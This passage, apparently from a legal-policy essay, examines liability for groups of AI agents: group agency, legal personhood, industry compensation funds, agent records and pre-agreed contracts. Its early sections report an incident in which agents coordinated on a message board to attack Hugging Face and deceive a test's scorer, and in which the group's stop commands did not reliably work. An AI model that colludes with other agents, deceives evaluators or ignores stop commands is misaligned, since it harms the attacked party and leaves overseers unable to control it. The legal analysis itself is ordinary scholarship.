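A group does not become an agent just because its vote produces a result that no member agrees with. It must also have goals that it pursues. List's examples of groups that fail this test include pedestrians on a street and workers on strike. The strikers cooperate, but each still acts as an individual. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They expect some agents to form group agents, as people form companies, and others only to interact, as people do in financial markets.

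The trading programs in the flash crash of 2010 were a crowd in this sense. Market prices arguably represented what the programs collectively knew, but each program had its own goal and they shared none. Their reactions to one another explain why prices fell, and saying that the group wanted prices to fall would add nothing to that explanation. The same is true of two pricing programs that keep prices high, since each serves its own owner.

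The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a much better candidate. Their message board was a shared record of what they knew, they had a common aim of deceiving the test's scorer, and they divided up the work and acted on the results. The strongest evidence is that some agents pressed others to ruin their own exercises so that the rest could learn something, which is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own score.

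The group was far from united, but List allows for this, because companies and governments also have factions. His test is whether we still need to describe the group as an agent to explain what it did overall. By that standard, the Hugging Face agents seem to have formed a loose group agent for several days in July 2026.

It is harder to say how a court would recognise such a group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of them could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The first sign is too broad for deciding liability. In their example, one agent gathers financial news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third analyses them and an orchestrating agent writes the report. The team can do something no member could do alone, but its goal came from whoever ordered the report. A stable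 cluster that keeps pursuing an aim nobody gave it would be better evidence.

Even a genuine group agent may not be fit to be held responsible. List adds three requirements. The agent must be able to judge right from wrong and respond to that judgment, it must have access to the relevant information, and it must have control over its choice. Many companies meet the first requirement through compliance departments and ethics committees, which can turn an employee's objection into a company decision.

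The Hugging Face agents had no reliable equivalent. Individual agents objected to the attack in writing, but the group's commands for stopping did not always work. The group could therefore pursue a goal but had no reliable way to decide that it shouldn't. Under List's theory, the group would probably be an agent, but not one that deserved blame.

Civil liability may require less than this. A reviewer of List's paper pointed out that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard, so an AI might act unreasonably in the legal sense without understanding morality. The reviewer suggested that its deployer could then be vicariously liable. That would help victims, but it depends on treating the AI like an employee, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has rejected.

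### Making a group of agents a legal person

Legislators could avoid the question of whether a group has beliefs by declaring it a legal person, since legal personality does not imply a mind or moral worth. US admiralty law, for example, lets a claimant sue a ship. A university can own buildings and sue people because this helps it to teach, and List would give AI systems legal rights only if doing so served human beings or other creatures that matter in themselves.

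In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they caused. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous.

The most practical objection to suing a group of agents is that it has no money. A claimant who sues a ship can have it sold, but a judgment against an emergent group with no assets is worth nothing. List answers that powerful AI systems should need a licence, which the state should grant only if the system has enough capital or insurance to pay for harm.

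That would work for a group that somebody sets up on purpose, but nobody would apply for a licence for a group that forms on its own. The Hugging Face agents began to organise themselves within hours. The state could instead require a deposit for every agent before it goes online, and use the deposit to compensate victims of any group that the agent joins. With $1,000 for each of 700 agents, the victims of a similar attack could claim up to $700,000. But this money would come from the agents' owners, and a law could make them pay victims directly without making the group a legal person.

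The membership of such a group is also unstable. An agent can join for a few minutes, copy itself or disappear when its task ends. The usual reply is that companies survive constant changes in their shareholders. Orrick likewise thought it irrelevant that people could buy and sell Ooki tokens, because the DAO consisted of whoever held them during the period in question. But this reasoning requires a record of the members. A blockchain shows which accounts held tokens on a given day, though not always who owned the accounts. A message board on which agents choose their own names shows much less, so a legislature would probably have to create a register of agents first.

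A group of AI agents is also hard to punish. In his interview with Franklin and Rachman, List observes that a court can strip a company of its assets and asks what the equivalent would be for AI. A court could order the agents' owners to shut them down, which would prevent more harm, but this would deter other groups only if their members cared about being shut down and changed their behaviour as a result. A fine on a company, by contrast, costs the shareholders money and gives the managers a reason to be careful. This difficulty is a serious objection to prosecuting a group of agents, but a weaker one to suing it, since the main purpose of a civil claim is compensation.

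The strongest objection is that owners would use the group to avoid liability. Critics of the European Parliament's idea, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that making companies legal persons has not relieved directors and employees of responsibility for their own actions. He also insists that nobody should escape liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

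This answer works for an owner who was personally at fault, but not for one who merely profited. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If an owner gave a group of agents $50,000 in capital and the group caused a loss of $1,000,000, the victim would recover 5% of that loss. Owners would therefore have a strong incentive to give risky work to such groups. The bZx founders allegedly had a similar aim when they replaced their company with a DAO, and the courts responded by looking for partners with unlimited liability.

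A statute could prevent this by keeping owners liable alongside the group. List himself suggests that where an AI system cannot be a responsible agent, its owners or operators should be strictly liable for the harm it does. Once owners or operators are liable, personhood for the group adds little except a way for victims to reach money that the agents hold jointly, as in the online shop example.

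Argentina may be the first country to test some of this. In October 2026 Matija Franklin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in the same interview that Argentina's government was considering recognizing AI-run corporations as legal entities. The proposal does not appear to have become law. Such a company would presumably have a founder, a registered name and a founding date, so a customer would at least know whom to sue. Whether the customer could collect anything would depend on how much capital the law required and whether the founder remained liable.

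Legal personhood would not help when the agents come from different companies and meet by chance. If agents from two AI-run companies caused harm together, the victim would face two defendants, each able to blame the other, just as with two ordinary companies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody has the power to settle disputes between platforms. Making each platform's agents a legal person would leave those disputes unresolved.

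## Proposals for harm that cannot be traced to anyone

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives three reasons why investigators may fail to find the agent that caused a harm. The record may be incomplete, it may be too complicated for anyone to pick out the decisive step, or there may be no decisive step because the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. They think investigators can attribute a harm of this kind only to all the participating agents together.

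One of their examples is a retail market in which many shopping agents react to the same price cut. Suppose 200,000 households let AI agents choose their electricity supplier. A small supplier cuts its price slightly, and most of the agents switch to it overnight. The supplier then has to buy extra power at a high price and raises its own price, so the agents move to the next-cheapest supplier. The small supplier collapses, owing an average of $300 each to 10,000 long-standing customers who had paid in advance and never used an agent.

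These customers lose $3 million between them. Each agent did what its household wanted, and no single household's switch made any difference. The supplier is insolvent, and the customers could win a negligence claim against the agents' developers only if a court decided that a careful developer would have slowed its agents down.

### An industry fund for crowds of algorithms

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, propose separate liability rules for three situations:

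| Situation | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A user delegates a task to one algorithm | A broker's trading system loses over $20 million of a client's money | The user, here the broker |
| People and algorithms work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions | Journalists and software sort through leaked documents and accuse an innocent person | Usually the software's producer, which can recover shares from the others involved |
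| Many algorithms react to one another | The flash crash of 2010 | An industry fund |

They reject a single rule for all three. They argue that making the operator strictly liable would be unfair when other companies created the risk, and that making every algorithm a legal person would not help a victim identify the responsible one among many. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021) also favour a fund for harm that existing liability law cannot assign to anyone.

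Beckers and Teubner's fund would pay only if neither of their other rules applied. A regulator would run it, and companies in the industry would pay into it in advance according to their market share. For trading programs, this would be a fairly small fee for access to the market. After a harm, the regulator could demand more from the companies with the most "problem-solving capacity", roughly those best able to undo the damage or prevent a repetition. The DES cases also used market share, but to divide the victim's loss after the harm.

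Suppose three companies supply the shopping agents and have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. The regulator has collected $1.2 million from them in proportion to their market shares, so they have paid $600,000, $360,000 and $240,000. The electricity customers lost $3 million, which leaves $1.8 million to collect. The regulator might demand most of it from a price-comparison website that all the agents used, because the website could have prevented the rush by limiting how many households switched each day.

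The regulator could also order companies to slow their algorithms down, separate them from one another or, as a last resort, shut them off. Beckers and Teubner take this idea from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up polluted land. Superfund also shows the risk of relying on industry money. Taxes on oil and chemical companies paid for much of the work until Congress let them lapse at the end of 1995. Congress restored them only in 2021 and 2022, and general taxpayers covered much of the cost in the meantime.

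### When the fund would pay

The fund would compensate victims only if the algorithms had together breached a legal duty, because Beckers and Teubner do not want to compensate investors for ordinary market swings. This condition seems to exclude the cases that most need a fund, in which every agent behaved reasonably. Even the flash crash might not qualify. Beckers and Teubner treat Navinder Sarao's spoofing as its trigger, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Even if they are right, a regulator would have to treat one man's offence as a breach by the whole network.

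They would answer that the breach belongs to the pool as a whole, so a victim does not have to find the particular algorithm that broke a rule. This works only if the law has rules about collective behaviour. Legislators could, for example, prohibit shopping agents from together moving more than 5% of a supplier's customers in one day. The electricity customers could then claim by showing that the agents had exceeded the limit, even though no household's agent had done anything wrong alone.

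Legislators could also compensate victims without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. Congress did this for people injured by certain vaccines when it created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the tax on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. The program has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. It limits awards for pain and suffering to $250,000 but has no similar limit for medical costs.

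Claimants often don't have to prove causation either. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine, and the program presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury began within a set time after vaccination. Such a table would be hard to write for AI agents, because they change every few months and one group's failure may never happen again in the same form. Doses of a vaccine are alike, and researchers can study what happens to millions of patients.

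### What a fund does to deterrence

The vaccine tax does little to encourage safety, because a careful manufacturer pays as much per dose as a careless one. This matters less for vaccines, which need a regulator's approval before sale, than it would for AI agents, most of which do not. A levy based on market share also does little to encourage safety. The second round of payments could even discourage it, because a company that had built good tools for slowing its agents would have more problem-solving capacity and might have to pay more as a result.

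Beckers and Teubner rely on the regulator's power to order preventive measures. The regulator could also charge less to companies with good safeguards, as insurers do. Zech (2021) argues in *Liability for AI* that liability rules mainly encourage whoever controls a risk to reduce it, so giving them up loses little deterrence when nobody clearly controls the risk. He suggests that social insurance might compensate victims in such cases.

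Companies in a pool might also monitor one another. *The Law and Economics of Cyber Risk Pooling* (Faure and Nieuwesteeg, 2018) studies arrangements in which companies share the cost of cyberattacks without an insurer. Each member pays towards the others' losses, so each has a reason to check that the others take care. The paper leaves open whether members can do this cheaply enough. Monitoring would probably cost more for companies whose only dealings with one another are chance encounters between their agents.

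Agents also interact across borders. In a 2023 review of Beckers and Teubner's book on the same scheme, García-Micó notes that a worldwide fund would need a level of international cooperation that is hard to reach. The book's more modest plan is for the EU to start a fund and for other countries to copy it, as they have copied some other EU rules.

A fund suits shared markets in which a regulator can identify the participating companies. It would be a bad remedy for an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, where one company ran every agent, because that company's competitors would pay for part of the damage.

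### Records, identities and a presumption

Other harms seem untraceable only because nobody kept the evidence. Srinivasan proposes three measures for these, including a compulsory record of every handover between agents, stating which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Another is a standard form of identity that links each agent to its developer, since even a perfect record is of little use if nobody knows whose agents appear in it.

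Her third measure is a clear rule for dividing liability when agents from several developers have teamed up without human approval. She does not choose a rule. Legislators could make the developers jointly and severally liable, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

The presumption would help someone like Lena, whose household assistant hired two other companies' agents and lost her photographs. She could claim from the assistant's developer without working out which agent had failed. The developer might escape liability by using the handover records to show that another company's agent had falsely confirmed that a copy of each photograph would survive. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to keep good records, which it can do far more easily than Lena.

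The presumption could be unfair to a developer that sells an orchestrating agent to other businesses and has no say in which agents those businesses let it hire. The developer could defend itself by proving that it had no say, and legislators could then apply the presumption to the business that deployed the agent. A bigger limitation is that many groups have no orchestrating agent. The shopping agents in the electricity market had none, so the presumption would not apply to anyone in that case.

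### A graph of who contributed what

Even with full records, a court needs a way to connect what the agents did to what people did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest examining three features of an AI system. The court would consider how strongly the system pursues goals in place of intent, its ability to predict outcomes in place of foresight, and its safety design in place of the standard of care. It would then place these findings in a graph of causes that also includes developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers and users. The aim is to divide blame among the people and companies without treating the AI as a legal person.

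In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a harmless instruction and could not supervise the copying, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. A graph would link the copying to the ScraperBots, then to CreatorBot, and then to the choices people made about CreatorBot. A court might then ask whether the developer had given CreatorBot any way to recognise protected material, or whether the user had seen it copy such material before.

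The substitute for intent is the least convincing part of the proposal. Almost every agent pursues goals, so goal pursuit shows little about what the people behind an agent wanted. Mukherjee and Chang reply that these features are only evidence for courts to use within existing doctrines such as vicarious liability. Safety design is better evidence of human fault because people decide which safeguards to install.

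### What existed by late 2026, and what records cannot show

Much of the technology for tracing agents was already available by late 2026:

- Anthropic's Model Context Protocol set out how agents connect to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol set out how they communicate across companies.
- OpenTelemetry, a software monitoring project, had published conventions for recording an agent's actions, decisions and use of tools.
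- Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gave agents identities and required a human sponsor for each.
- Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January, let a merchant see that an agent had made a purchase instead of the cardholder.

NIST, the US standards agency, had also started an initiative on agent standards in February, with identity as a priority. Srinivasan thinks the missing piece is a law requiring companies to use such tools. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) adds that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

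Agents are hardest to identify on the open internet, where no widely trusted body issues them credentials. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues say agents need something like Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check websites.

Records also have limits that better technology will not remove. A company's digital signature on a log proves that the company vouched for it, but the log could still be false. In the electricity market, a complete record would show how sensible choices by 200,000 agents led to the supplier's collapse, but the customers would still have no one to sue.

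The records would still be useful when harm cannot be traced to anyone. Without them, a regulator could not distinguish harm that had no culprit from harm whose culprit had kept poor records, and an industry fund would pay for both. Tracing would help most when the agents in a chain belong to different companies, since a company that runs all the agents can already keep a full log.

### Contracts agreed in advance

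Companies that expect their agents to deal with one another can settle many questions beforehand. Blycha and colleagues propose a system for doing so, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each agent's owner would register the agent under the name of a person or company and write a mandate limiting what it may do, in a form that software can check. Two companies whose agents deal with each other would sign a contract in the same form. Before an agent took an action covered by the contract, software would check the terms and allow the action, refuse it or refer it elsewhere, to a person if necessary. The system would later compare the two companies' records and note any mismatch.

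Blycha and colleagues' system could help in a case described by Reid and colleagues. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. Under the system, the software would check the limit again just before the purchase and stop it. If the purchase still went through, the contract would determine what the companies owed each other.

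It is uncertain whether the system would work this well. Blycha and colleagues call its ability to prevent such failures a design claim, and in November they were still running simulations to measure how much harm it avoids. Companies can also stay outside the system, although registered companies could refuse to deal with them. Such refusals are realistic, as some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts when they cannot tell what the customer authorised.

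The larger gap is that an outsider harmed by the two companies' agents is not a party to their contract and must rely on the general law, which may offer no remedy. Blycha and colleagues accept this. They say the most significant legal question their proposal leaves open is how such contracts relate to ordinary liability, and they note that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has not settled it for groups of agents either. Even if the developers of the shopping agents had signed a contract dividing losses among themselves, the failed supplier's customers would have no claim under it.

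The companies could, however, agree to compensate outsiders. Since 1999, English law has allowed people who did not sign a contract to enforce terms meant for their benefit, and US courts have a similar rule. Few companies would volunteer, but an online marketplace could require this of every company whose agents trade there, much as the law requires drivers to insure against injuring strangers. If all the companies also paid into a common account, the marketplace would have a small version of Beckers and Teubner's fund and could choose to pay victims without proof that anyone had breached a duty.

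Contracts therefore suit chains of companies that know one another and marketplaces that control who may enter. They are of little use when agents meet by chance on a public message board, because their owners may not know there is anyone to sign a contract with.
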